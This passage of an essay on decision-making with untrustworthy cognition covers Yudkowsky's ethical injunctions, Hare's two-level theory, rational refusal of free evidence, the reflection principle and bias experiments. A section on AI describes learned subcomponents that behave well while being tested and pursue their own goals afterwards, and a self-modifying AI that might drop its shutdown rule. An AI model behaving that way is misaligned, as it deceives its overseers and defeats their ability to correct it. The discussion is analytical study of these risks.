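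Limited hardware has too little memory, time or computing power. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. An ideal agent would calculate the digit. A real agent almost certainly can't, so it is sensible to treat the digit like a coin toss, value the payment at 0.5 and take the 0.6. They propose a standard that supports this answer. Over a long series of choices, an agent should keep testing any easily computed strategy whose predicted payoff is higher than the agent expects to get, and should keep relying on strategies whose predictions prove accurate. Such an agent will learn the right odds for remote digits of π even if it doesn't start with them.

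Faulty hardware sometimes gives wrong results, but its errors don't favor any particular result. Suppose radiation occasionally flips a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a spacecraft computer's memory. Engineers can install several computers and have the spacecraft act on the majority result, since the same error is unlikely to affect most of them at once.

Hostile hardware makes errors that tend to serve goals the agent does not endorse. For example, an official who awards road contracts might sincerely find, year after year, that his brother-in-law has put in the best bid. Judging the bids again the next day won't help him, because the same bias will affect his second judgment.

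A numerical example shows how much the direction of the errors matters. Suppose a leader has 1,000 opportunities to do something drastic for the common good, such as suspending an election. The act would do 10 units of good in 100 cases and 10 units of harm in the other 900. The leader acts whenever doing so seems beneficial.

| How the leader decides | Beneficial acts done | Harmful acts done | Net result |
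|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Errs at random in 20% of cases | 80 | 180 | −1,000 |
| Errs at random in 20% of cases, but takes the majority of five independent judgments | 94 | 52 | about +420 |
| Sees every beneficial act as beneficial, and a third of the harmful ones too | 100 | 300 | −2,000 |
| Never acts, whatever seems beneficial | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random errors alone can justify a flat rule against the act. A leader who errs in a fifth of cases does worse by relying on a single judgment than by never acting, because harmful opportunities far outnumber beneficial ones. But this leader can do better than the rule by judging each case several times. Repetition doesn't help the leader whose errors favour the act if the same 300 harmful acts look good every time. For that leader, the rule is the best option unless someone else can check the judgment.

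### "The ends don't justify the means"

The phrase comes from Justin Corwin. Yudkowsky quotes him, without a source, at the start of the October 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*: "I think of myself as running on hostile hardware." Yudkowsky himself writes of "corrupted" or "untrusted" hardware. In the short wiki entry *Corrupted Hardware*, Grognor and Eugine_Nier apply the term to thoughts and behaviours that serve purposes relevant to our ancestors instead of the morals and preferences we profess.

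One can set out Yudkowsky's argument in four steps:

1. Evolution has shaped people so that some acts which benefit themselves seem to them to be for the good of others.
2. The person who is about to act cannot detect this distortion by looking inward.
3. When people have acted on such judgments in the past, the results have been bad.
4. People should therefore adopt a rule against these acts, and keep to it even when breaking it seems to benefit everyone.

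His main example of the first step is a young revolutionary who believes he is morally better than the corrupt people in charge. He overthrows them, and power corrupts him too. He never planned this. He behaves this way because his ancestors did and left more descendants as a result. The wiki entry *Ethical injunction* adds a reason why he would be sincere. Corrupt behaviour brings a reproductive advantage, but people who look corrupt have trouble getting power, and the surest way not to look corrupt is to believe honestly that one never will be.

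The second step explains the odd wording of the rule. Yudkowsky tells people to refrain from seizing power even when it *would* benefit the tribe, not just when it *seems* that it would. If the rule mentioned only what seems true, he expects people to answer that in their case it really is true. A distorted judgment feels like a plain fact about the world, so a rule against trusting distorted judgments would never appear to apply.

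Classical decision theory can handle some untrusted hardware, so Yudkowsky somewhat overstates the case when he says that such hardware seems to lie wholly outside it. A Bayesian can correct for a thermometer that reads two degrees too high by subtracting two degrees. Similarly, the biased leader in the table could reason that of 400 acts that seem beneficial to him, only 100 are, and so he should refrain. But he has to make this correction with the same biased brain. He may accept the one-in-four figure for leaders in general, then review his own case and conclude that he is an exception. Classical theory leaves this problem out because it assumes that the final step of reasoning is sound. Researchers have since tried to do without that assumption in work on agents who doubt their own updating.

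The rule therefore refers to an act the agent can recognise, such as murder or cheating to gain power, and not to the agent's estimate of the benefits. Yudkowsky still thinks that consequences make acts right or wrong. He describes the principle that the end does not justify the means as "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". On this view, a person sees that reasoning in a certain way has awful consequences and stops reasoning that way.

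Yudkowsky tests the idea on a familiar thought experiment, in which the only way to stop a train from killing five people is to push one innocent person into its path. He offers the reply that pushing would be right among artificial minds that power could not corrupt, but that humans can never have the certainty the story stipulates. He then calls this reply a dodge, because he thinks the world is unkind enough that people can fairly be made to face such choices. Every legal system, for instance, embodies some answer to the question of how many innocent people may go to jail so that the guilty do too, even if nobody has written the number down.

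### Injunctions and Hare's two levels

A few days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky discussed the general problem of things one shouldn't do "even if they seem to be the right thing to do". An example from the wiki is that one shouldn't rob a bank even with a plan to give the money to a good cause. Such a rule can be consistent with doing the right thing because the act a person judges to be right may not be. People don't notice the error at the time, but they can know in advance that they often make such errors.

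*Ethical injunction* also defends such rules on a different ground, using the example of a priest who hears a confession from someone planning a murder. The priest could apparently save a life by going to the police, but the murderer confesses only because he expects the priest to keep silent. If priests were known to make exceptions for murder, people planning murders wouldn't confess, and priests would have nothing to report. This argument would apply equally to a priest with perfect judgment, so it doesn't support the claim that human judgment is corrupt. It is closer to the case of the blackmailer who leaves alone anyone unable to pay. Some rules can be defended with both arguments, which makes it easy to mistake the strength of one for the strength of the other.

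Readers of *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* pointed out that the incorruptible AI plays much the same role as the "archangel" in *Moral Thinking* (1981), by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare imagined two extreme kinds of moral thinker. The archangel knows all the facts, thinks instantly and has no bias towards himself, so he can work out the best act afresh in each situation. The "prole" has human weaknesses to an extreme degree and cannot reason this way at all, so he has to rely on simple principles picked up from others.

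Hare thought that everyone is partly like each of them. In quiet moments people can think critically, a little like the archangel, about which principles would have the best results if people like themselves came to hold them. In the heat of the moment they should mostly follow those principles, because they are short of time and information and are good at persuading themselves that whatever suits them is right. Hare's answer to stories like the one about the train was that people choose their principles for the situations they are likely to meet, so a good principle can still give the wrong answer in an invented case.

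The two accounts share a structure, but Hare's rests on both limited hardware (a lack of time and information) and hostile hardware (a bias towards oneself), while Yudkowsky's rests almost entirely on the bias. One commenter on his essay objected that no one can calculate the remote consequences of an act in a complicated world, so any agent must fall back on rules of thumb that have worked before. If that is right, moral rules would remain useful even to a person with no selfish bias, but that person would have good reason to drop a rule when better information arrived. A person with a hostile bias has to be wary of doing so, since the bias may be what makes the new information look better.

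### Objections

**The rule comes from the same brain.** If we can't trust a brain to judge whether to seize power, it is hard to see why we should trust it to choose a rule about seizing power. The defence has to be that the bias affects only some judgments. In Yudkowsky's story, it distorts a person's judgment when they stand to gain from a particular act, so someone who thinks about such acts in general, with nothing to gain, may escape it. The lecturer does something similar when she covers the names before reading any essays.

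This defence is reasonable, but it has limits, because people usually have some stake in a general rule. A rule against seizing power is convenient for those who already have it, and a person may choose a strict rule for others while leaving room in it for himself. It helps if several people with opposed interests agree on the rule, since their biases then pull in different directions and a majority can correct the resulting errors. A person alone has less protection, and there is also the question of who checks the people who set the rules.

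**The metaphor of the brain as corrupted hardware may not hold.** A computer's hardware runs whatever software the user installs and has no aims of its own. If the brain is the hardware and conscious reasoning is the software, selfish motives look more like a second program than a defect in the machine. Calling the brain corrupted also suggests that it has departed from an uncorrupted version, but no one has ever seen a human mind without selfish motives, so it isn't clear that anyone could remove them and leave the reasoning intact.

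The argument works without the metaphor, as long as some part of the agent makes errors that lean towards ends the agent rejects. But it is then unclear which ends belong to the agent. Grognor and Eugine_Nier take the person's professed morals as the standard. According to the evolutionary story, though, people sincerely profess those morals partly because doing so helped their ancestors to gain power. The same process would then have produced both the altruism and the corruption, and biology gives no reason to call one the agent and the other the hardware. A person can still side with the altruism, but that is a choice about what to value.

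The evidence is thin. Yudkowsky appeals to "historical statistics" on the results of such reasoning, but the essay contains none. A proper test would count not only the revolutions that ended in tyranny, which are easy to recall, but also the occasions on which someone broke a rule for the common good and was right, which may attract less notice. One commenter asked for a definition of "corrupt" and for evidence that the powerful are more corrupt than other people. There is also a simpler explanation of why power seems to corrupt, which is that a person's habits stay the same but do more damage once he has power. For example, a builder who does favours for his friends is just a good friend, but if he became a minister and kept doing them, he would be corrupt.

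The conclusion can hold without the evolutionary explanation. If people who break important rules for good causes mostly do harm, a rule against doing so makes sense whatever causes their errors. But the advice then depends entirely on evidence about how that particular kind of act has turned out. In November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, several posts on the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Yudkowsky's essay, one with a title calling fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable. The FTX case closely resembles the bank-robbery example, but it is only one case, and it was chosen because it went wrong.

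Moral feelings and institutions came from biological and cultural evolution, not from people studying their own biases and designing rules to counter them. This doesn't refute the argument, since a rule can have a good justification that played no part in its origin. But it does mean that we shouldn't assume existing rules fit existing biases. Some rules may have survived because compliance is easy to check. For example, it is much easier to find out whether someone killed than whether the killing was for the best. Other rules may have survived because they kept people obedient.

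It also matters to those who reject consequentialism. They would say that pushing someone in front of a train is wrong in itself, and would be just as wrong if the person pushing had flawless judgment. To them, Yudkowsky gives a poor reason for a sound conclusion. He addresses his argument to people who would push if they trusted themselves.

**Other minds would need other rules.** Yudkowsky raises the case of minds with the opposite distortion, which exaggerate the harm that their own benefits do to others. They would need a rule that tells them to help themselves even when this seems to hurt the group. Without it, they would stop breathing for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. The rule would occasionally lead one of them to take something and do net harm to the others, but it would still be worth following. Humans accept a similar loss in the other direction when someone doesn't steal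 a loaf of bread that would have helped them more than the theft hurt the baker.

The right rule depends on which way an agent's errors lean, and the agent can't find that out by introspection. This is more a consequence of the view than an objection to it, but it makes the view harder to apply. The direction also differs between people, so advice to distrust any thought that favours oneself is good for ambitious people but bad for scrupulous ones, who may already give up more than anyone could reasonably ask.

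A fixed rate of error does not justify an absolute rule, because a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm from frequent mistakes. The biased leader in the table is right one time in four when he judges an act to be beneficial. If the beneficial acts did 40 units of good instead of 10, acting on every such judgment would yield 4,000 units of good and 3,000 of harm, and he would do better to break the rule. Similarly, someone who killed one person to save 500, with even a 1 per cent chance of being right, would save five people on average for the one killed.

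A defender of the rule can reply that the error rate may rise with the estimated stakes. The leader estimates the stakes with the same judgment he uses for everything else, and a bias that can make a harmful act look good can also make it look enormously good. If judgments that an act will bring ten times the benefit are right only a tenth as often, the expected benefit is no higher. An exception for emergencies would also be risky, because a leader who wants to act will tend to conclude that there is one. *Ethical injunction* mentions this danger when it recommends injunctions as protection from one's own cleverness, particularly from bad bets on rare, extreme events.

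The reply works when only the agent believes the stakes are high. It is much weaker when other people with nothing to gain can also see the train and the five people on the track. So the argument supports a strict rule for acts that only the agent believes are necessary. For other acts, letting someone else decide when an exception applies would be enough.

### Minds without the human distortion

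Yudkowsky limits his conclusion to humans, as his title indicates. He argues that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific adaptation that depends on specific brain circuits, so it would not appear by itself in the code of a well-designed AI. He would not treat it as a warning sign if such an AI judged, after accounting for the effect on people who heard about it, that it should sacrifice one person to save five.

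A commenter on the essay questioned whether the adaptation is so specific. If seizing power pays off in general, competition could favour it among artificial minds as it did among apes, and Yudkowsky's claim would then hold only for an AI without rivals. Another replied that a benevolent AI could do anything its rivals could, so it need not lose to them. A third disagreed because a benevolent AI would refrain from some things its rivals would do.

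A more basic difficulty with the claim is that hostile hardware doesn't have to take the human form. It requires only a part with its own goals, and *Embedded Agency* describes a general way such parts can arise. When engineers don't know how to solve a problem directly, they often search through a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well, as in machine learning. The program they find may pursue a goal that was merely correlated with good performance during the search. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction but produced organisms that want all sorts of other things.

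On Yudkowsky's own account, a search process created the human distortion without anyone intending it. An AI that came out of another search might also have unintended distortions, though there is no particular reason to expect the same ones. His claim may well be true of an AI whose designers understood and chose every part, but it applies much less to one that its makers found by trial and error.

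Such a part could also spoil the evidence about itself. Yudkowsky's third step relies on a record of how certain judgments have turned out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a part that recognised it was being tested might perform well to survive the test, and pursue its own ends only afterwards. They compare this to a program that prints 1 for a very long time and then prints 0. No practical number of 1s can prove that the 0 will never come. A human bias has no such foresight, and past revolutionaries did not behave well or badly in order to mislead anyone about the next one.

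Yudkowsky thought some AIs would need injunctions. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his earlier and much longer work on AI design, has sections on them, and *Ethical Injunctions* opens with an unfinished AI. It can modify itself, but its programmers are still loading and testing its goals, and it might correctly deduce from these half-finished goals that it ought to do something monstrous. Yudkowsky wants such a conclusion to shut the AI down automatically, without giving the goal system another chance to work out what is right. He admits that he does not have the mathematics for this.

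In this example the AI may reason flawlessly from bad goals, so better evidence or more careful thought would only bring it to the monstrous conclusion sooner. Yudkowsky also did not want the injunction to change what the AI values or to work for its own preservation, an idea he found frightening. The AI's own goals, which may be faulty, therefore determine whether it keeps the shutdown rule the next time it rewrites itself.

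## Refusing evidence when one's own updating may fail

An agent that distrusts its own judgment can adopt a rule, as Yudkowsky advises, and keep to it no matter how good the case for breaking it looks. It can also avoid evidence that would make that case look good. Good's theorem seems to rule this out when the evidence is free. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth (2023) argues that the theorem applies only to agents who are certain they will update correctly, and that agents have good reason not to be certain of this.

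### Neth's argument

Some presentations of Good's proof describe it as assuming that the agent conditionalises. Neth points out that the proof requires the agent to be certain beforehand that it will conditionalise. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a woman who will conditionalise but thinks she might not. If she is certain she will and a stroke tomorrow prevents her, the theorem still applies, but it won't help her.

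Neth argues that nobody should be certain in advance that they will conditionalise tomorrow, since this is an ordinary question about the world. Psychologists have documented many ways in which people update incorrectly, and someone who reads about them has reason to suspect that she does the same. Certainty would also be impossible to correct, because conditionalising cannot raise a probability from zero. An agent that starts out certain it won't fail will remain certain even after learning that it has taken a drug that impairs reasoning. Neth adds that any physical agent can malfunction, including an artificial one.

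In Neth's first example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice, and she has to choose one of three bets on the second toss. The safe bet pays nothing either way. The other two, one on heads and one on tails, win $1 if she is right and lose $2 if she is wrong. Each of these has an expected value of −$0.50, so if she chooses now she takes the safe bet.

Ann may watch the first toss before she chooses. The result is not evidence about the second toss, so if she reasons correctly she will still take the safe bet. But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. A head on the first toss would then make her 90 per cent confident of a tail on the second, and a tail would make her equally confident of a head. After a head, she would value the bet on tails at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and take it, though by her current estimate it is worth −$0.50.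 Watching the toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should look away however small ε is.

Looking away costs Ann nothing here, because the first toss is useless to her. In a second example it is useful. The coin now has an unknown bias, and a head on the first toss would make a head on the second two-thirds likely. Ann can take the safe bet, a mild bet that wins or loses $1, or a wild bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she chooses now, she expects nothing. If she watches and updates correctly, she will take the mild bet on whichever side came up, which is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = $0.33. But with probability ε she will read too much into a single toss and take the wild bet, which is worth 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $10 = −$2. The expected value of watching is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, and this is negative once ε exceeds 1/7. (Neth has the overconfident Ann arrive at exactly 90 per cent, where the mild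 and wild bets are tied at $0.80. The example needs her to be slightly more confident than that, but the threshold of 1/7 stays the same.)

Ann refuses the evidence because she thinks she might commit either error, though she may never do so. Her worry can be sensible if, as Neth supposes, all her friends have fallen for the gambler's fallacy and she resembles them. It isn't irrational for Ann to foresee her own mistakes, even though this means planning around a later self who may be irrational.

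Critics have objected to rival decision theories that use imprecise probabilities, like the one Wheeler defends, because they sometimes recommend avoiding free information. Neth replies that the standard theory recommends the same to anyone who doubts their own updating, so the objection is much weaker.

### How an error affects the choice

The earlier example of Good's theorem shows how much a given error lowers the agent's expected payoff. Hypothesis H has a probability of 0.7. Act A wins 10 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false, while act B yields 0 either way. The agent's expected payoff is 4 if it chooses at once and 5 if it first runs the free test, which is right 80 per cent of the time.

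Now suppose there is a probability ε that the agent will read the test backwards. It will then pick B after a positive result and gain nothing in those 62 cases out of 100. After a negative result it will pick A and lose 100 in total over the other 38 cases. Its average payoff when it reads the test backwards is −1, so the expected payoff from testing is

5(1 − ε) + (−1)ε = 5 − 6ε

This falls below 4 once ε exceeds 1/6, so an agent that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of reading the test backwards should refuse the test.

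Other errors have different thresholds, and some have none. The last row of the table adds an act C, which yields 12 if H is true and −1,000 if it is false. An agent that updates correctly never picks C, because C is better than A only if the probability of H is above 0.998.

| What the agent does with probability ε | Average payoff when it does so | Expected payoff from testing | Refuse the test if |
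|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the result backwards | −1 | 5 − 6ε | ε > 1/6 |
| Treats every result as negative | 0 | 5 − 5ε | ε > 1/5 |
| Treats every result as positive | 4 | 5 − ε | never |
| Treats a negative result as positive, but only when H is false | 2.6 | 5 − 2.4ε | ε > 5/12 |
| Becomes certain of whatever the result suggests | 5 | 5 | never |
| Becomes certain of whatever the result suggests, with act C available | −53.3 | 5 − 58.3ε | ε > about 1/58 |

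If A and B are the only acts available, an agent that always jumps to certainty loses nothing, because it chooses the same act as it would with the correct probability. If C is also available, even a 2 per cent chance of the same error makes the test a bad idea. The frequency of an error is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent should take the test unless we also know which acts it can choose from.

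Treating every result as positive biases the agent towards A, which it would have picked without the test. This bias can waste the test, but it makes the test harmful only if the misreadings occur mainly when A is the wrong act. That would happen if a hostile part of the agent favoured A for its own reasons and interfered most when the evidence was against A.

Under-reacting to evidence is safer than over-reacting. Suppose a negative result should lower the agent's probability for H from 0.7 to 0.37 but lowers it only to 0.55. If the payoffs depend only on H, the agent cannot end up with a worse act than A, the act it would have picked without looking. The advantage of one act over another changes at a constant rate as the probability of H changes, so an act that was no better than A at 0.7 and is better at 0.55 must be better still at 0.37. An agent that overshoots 0.37 may switch to an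 act that is worse than A at 0.37.

Neth proves that for every agent with any doubt about its updating, there is some decision in which it should refuse free evidence. The proof starts from a case where the agent's later probability might differ from the correct one, and constructs a bet that looks good at the wrong probability and bad at the correct one. The bet applies only if the evidence in question turns up, which extends the proof even to an agent that under-reacts. Suppose a positive test should raise the probability of H to 0.90 but might raise it only to 0.80. The agent could face a bet against H that applies only after a positive result and is worth taking only if the probability of H is below 0.85. The agent can see beforehand that this is a bad bet, but might take it after a positive result.

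The theorem shows that such a decision exists, but not that the agent will ever face one. It also assumes that the agent's departures from conditionalising are unrelated to which act is really best. Neth mentions a clairvoyant who violates this assumption. She sees a fair coin land heads, foresees that the next toss will be tails, and does better by not conditionalising on what she saw. When the assumption holds, doubt about one's updating can only lower the value of information or leave it unchanged.

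### The reflection principle

Philosophers have also asked what someone should believe now, given what she expects to believe later. Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer in 1984, which he called Reflection. In symbols, where P is a person's present probability and P_later is the one she will have at some later time,

P(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

An agent should be 80 per cent confident of rain now, on the supposition that she will be 80 per cent confident of it tomorrow morning. Her present confidence should therefore equal the average of her possible later levels of confidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Skyrms used this kind of trust in one's later beliefs to extend Good's theorem.

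Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a bookmaker's argument. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) illustrates the argument with a boy called Pierino, who values one block as much as three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He is willing to sell three marbles for one block now, and in a year he will be willing to buy them back for nine blocks. He would end up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. People who expect their later beliefs to be inconsistent with their present ones can lose in a similar way by trading bets.

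By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on such arguments, and he used the example of a weather forecaster instead. The forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news. His methods are clearly flawed, because anyone who studies them can see that his morning forecast will be below 20 per cent whatever data come in overnight. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must at least lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may later hold.

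Ulysses poses the obvious problem. He knows that when he hears the Sirens he will think it a good idea to steer towards them, but he shouldn't think so now. Van Fraassen acknowledges that most of his critics' examples were of this kind. The forecaster's case is convincing because the morning forecast will rest on more data and the same competence, whereas Ulysses expects to have more data but be less competent.

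*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six types of counterexample to Reflection. The best known comes from David Christensen, who imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone knows that she is about to take LSQ and what it will do, Reflection requires her to be that confident already. In another example, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten. She should not therefore be 90 per cent confident now that she is eating something else. In a third, a magician is so eloquent that he can persuade anyone that he knows how a coin landed, whether or not he does.

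Hardly anyone thinks Reflection is correct in its original form, given these examples, and *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, a paper on the bookmaker's argument, reports that most philosophers find it implausible. Briggs keeps a qualified version, in which a person should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalise on true evidence, and should come close to obeying it if she is only nearly certain.

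The test with H illustrates what "close" means. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent will read the result backwards. If it ends up at 0.90, it either read a positive result correctly or misread a negative one. Allowing for both, its present probability for H, conditional on ending up at 0.90, should be 0.87. Conditional on ending up at 0.37, it should be 0.45.

A bookmaker can still profit from someone who violates Reflection. Before she takes the drug, she would accept a cent or less for a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, and afterwards she would buy it back for 99 cents. Briggs says this exposes self-doubt rather than incoherence, which seems right. Her beliefs fit together before she takes the drug. She loses money because she can foresee a bad trade but cannot prevent it, which is also Ann's situation.

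Ann's case also shows why it isn't enough for errors to cancel out. Briggs discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's character "Rational Joe", who sometimes gives evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, but expects his later confidence to be right on average. If Ann commits the gambler's fallacy with her fair coin, she is also right on average, because she is as likely to end up at 90 per cent for heads as at 10 per cent. She still loses money, because each time she arrives at 90 per cent the right figure is 50. Faulty hardware, like hostile hardware, can therefore justify deliberate ignorance.

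### Handing decisions to a later self

Reflection is a stronger condition than trust requires. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, that the choice be based on their probabilities rather than one's own. They compare this to giving the person power of attorney.

This can hold where Reflection fails. Suppose a woman thinks two possibilities, a and b, equally likely. She knows an expert who will be 90 per cent confident of a if a is true, and 80 per cent confident of b if b is true. If she learned that the expert was 90 per cent confident of a, she would become certain of a, because the expert is never that confident of a when b is true. Reflection says she should become only 90 per cent confident. She would still gladly let the expert choose for her, since the expert will be closer to the truth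 than she is whether a or b is true.

Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is the person's own present estimate. If she supposes that the expert will put the value of a house at £300,000 or more, she must now, on that supposition, put it at £300,000 or more herself. The same goes for "at most". A person who meets this condition for every quantity will be happy to let the expert make every decision, and a person who violates it for even one quantity can face a decision that she would rather make herself.

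The expert can be the person's own later self, as in Dorst and colleagues' discussion of betting. Somebody can offer her two decisions, one now and one later, each with the option not to bet, and be sure of taking her money if and only if she doesn't trust her later self in this sense.

Applied to the test, the theorem explains the threshold of 1/6. B is the better act only if the probability of H is below 0.5. With no chance of misreading, the agent can trust a later probability of 0.37. As ε grows, so does the probability that the agent should now give H, supposing that its later probability will be 0.37. This reaches 0.5 when ε is 1/6, and for any larger ε the agent would do better to pick A even when its later self would choose B.

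When ε is 0.1, the agent should still let its later self choose between A and B, which has an expected payoff of 4.4. But if A's payoff when H is true were 15 instead of 10, choosing at once would be worth 7.5 and testing about 7.0, so the agent should refuse the test.

Few people trust anyone with every decision, and narrower trust is often enough. The essay *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident when she says 75 per cent, because the best estimate is then 70. One can still do better by letting her decide any simple bet on the weather, because the benefit depends on how good her forecasts are overall. Similarly, the lecturer who covers the names can trust her later self's judgement on almost everything, including the quality of an anonymous essay, without trusting it on an essay whose author she has just recognised.

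### Losses without a malfunction

In the cases so far, the later self has made a mistake. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, consider people who reason soundly but whose minds don't respond perfectly to the world. A man sits in a café waiting for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. If it is the friend, the man always feels sure that it is. If it is a stranger, he still feels sure half the time that it is his friend, and he can't tell this feeling from the one he has when he is right.

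Some philosophers would say that when he sees his friend, his evidence is that it is his friend, so he should be certain of it. If he plans to respond this way, he will also, in a quarter of all cases, be certain that a stranger is his friend. Suppose that hugging his friend is worth 1 to him and hugging a stranger is worth −4. If he had to decide without looking, he would stay in his seat and get 0. If he looks up and follows the plan, he expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5.

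He doesn't have to refuse to look, though, because he can change the plan. Isaacs and Russell show that the most accurate plan is to be two-thirds confident when he feels sure, since it is his friend in two-thirds of those cases. At that confidence, he would stay in his seat unless a mistake were less embarrassing. With this plan, looking is never worse than not looking.

Another of their examples has no such remedy. A boy's chance of getting into a music school is 90 per cent if he wins a competition and 10 per cent if he loses, but his older sibling cares so much that they can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent confident that he will get in. If he wins and the sibling tries to move to 90 per cent, they end up at 100. Whether the sibling should react to the news depends on how one measures accuracy. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance from the truth, the expected penalty after a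 win is 0.1 for becoming certain and 0.25 for staying at 50 per cent, so reacting is better. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for being certain of something false is infinite, so ignoring the news is better.

The same disagreement arises with bets. Suppose the boy wins, and someone offers his sibling a bet that pays 1 if he is admitted and loses 2 if he is not. Accepting is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A sibling who still put his chance of admission at 50 per cent would have declined, so the news helped. But if the bet loses 20 instead of 2, a sibling who has become certain he will be admitted will still accept, even though accepting is now worth −1.1.

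In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to treating the two examples alike. He says that a person who can't hold the confidence the evidence supports may choose the least bad of the available states, but all of them are still wrong. Imperfect sensors, however, are no sign of irrationality. This distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a person with poor sensors can allow for them in advance, while a person who can't hold the right belief may have to avoid the news.

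Das's *The Value of Biased Information* describes a case in which the agent misreads nothing and conditionalises perfectly. A man is about to enter a room and examine a wall. He is 99 per cent confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that it is white sandalwood under red light, and the same chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood scented with sandalwood perfume. He knows that at most one of these tricks is being used.

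Das assumes that the man learns by looking that the wall is red, if it is red, and by smelling that it is sandalwood, if it is sandalwood. If the wall is red sandalwood, he learns both facts and becomes certain. If it is white sandalwood, he learns only that it is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume trick. If it is red but ordinary wood, he learns only that it is red, which rules out the lighting trick. In each of the last two cases, his confidence rises to about 99.5 per cent. So he knows before he goes in that his confidence will rise whatever the wall is like.

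Suppose someone is 0.99 confident that a wall is red sandalwood, and that entering the room to look will raise his confidence above 0.9925 whatever he sees. He must choose between a sure payment of 0.9925 and a ticket that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. He now prefers the sure payment, because he values the ticket at 0.99, but after looking he will always prefer the ticket. Given his current confidence, that later choice is a mistake, so he should choose before he enters the room. Das proves that for any inquiry bound to raise one's confidence in some claim, there is a decision one should make before inquiring.

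The man is in the position of van Fraassen's forecaster, since his present confidence of 99 per cent lies outside the range of confidence he may come to have. Whether anyone is ever in this position depends on whether Das's view of evidence is right. If the man learns only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood, he learns the same thing in all three cases, and his confidence stays at 99 per cent. People who think that evidence consists of how things seem can take the example as a reason to reject Das's view.

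### Do people update in their own favour?

An agent that worries about hostile hardware needs to know whether its errors lean towards its own interests. An experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995) suggests that they do. Pairs of participants received the same material from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they bargained over a settlement. If they failed to agree, they paid legal costs and had to accept the amount a judge had awarded.

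Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles while reading, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who found out later. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award were also further apart when they had known their roles while reading, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. A reader's role did not affect the judge's decision, so an ideal reasoner would have made the same prediction in either group.

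This is good evidence of a bias, because the people who learned their role first were chosen at random. But the experiment doesn't measure ε. A pair can fail to settle because both sides are slightly biased or because one side is very biased, and the experiment doesn't show how often a given person would have made a better decision by knowing less.

Politics is a harder test because people already have views of their own. In two experiments, Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, had students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action and told them to be even-handed. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent more effort attacking the others. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's. This pattern was clearest among those who knew most about politics, and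 their views tended to become more extreme. If that is typical, a well-informed partisan has more reason than an ignorant one to distrust how further reading will change her views.

Larger studies since then have been more reassuring. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, gave more than 10,000 people factual corrections on 52 issues and found no issue on which the correction strengthened people's mistaken beliefs. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, assigned evidence at random in three survey experiments, and people on both sides generally moved their views in the direction of the evidence they received. People can rate hostile arguments unfairly and still learn from them. However, neither study exactly repeated Taber and Lodge's design or showed that people move as far as they should.

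A partisan who updates too little on evidence learns less from it than she could, but she has no reason to avoid it when her decision depends only on the question at issue. She would have a reason if she expected to update in the wrong direction or too far. On present evidence, that seems less common among ordinary partisans than the 2006 results suggested. The bargaining experiment is more worrying, because the readers had money at stake and some of them made worse predictions than others who read the same pages.

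### Who estimates the error rate?

The advice to refuse evidence when ε exceeds some threshold faces the same objection as Yudkowsky's rule, because the agent has to estimate ε with the faculty it suspects. Suppose an agent reads the test backwards a quarter of the time but believes it does so only a tenth of the time. It expects 4.4 from testing but will get 3.5 on average, less than the 4 it could have had by choosing without the test. A hostile part would have good reason to make the agent underestimate ε in this way.

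An agent can also overestimate the risk that it will update badly. A man who dreads a medical result can use doubt about his own judgment as an excuse, telling himself that he would only overreact, and so avoid a test that would have helped him.

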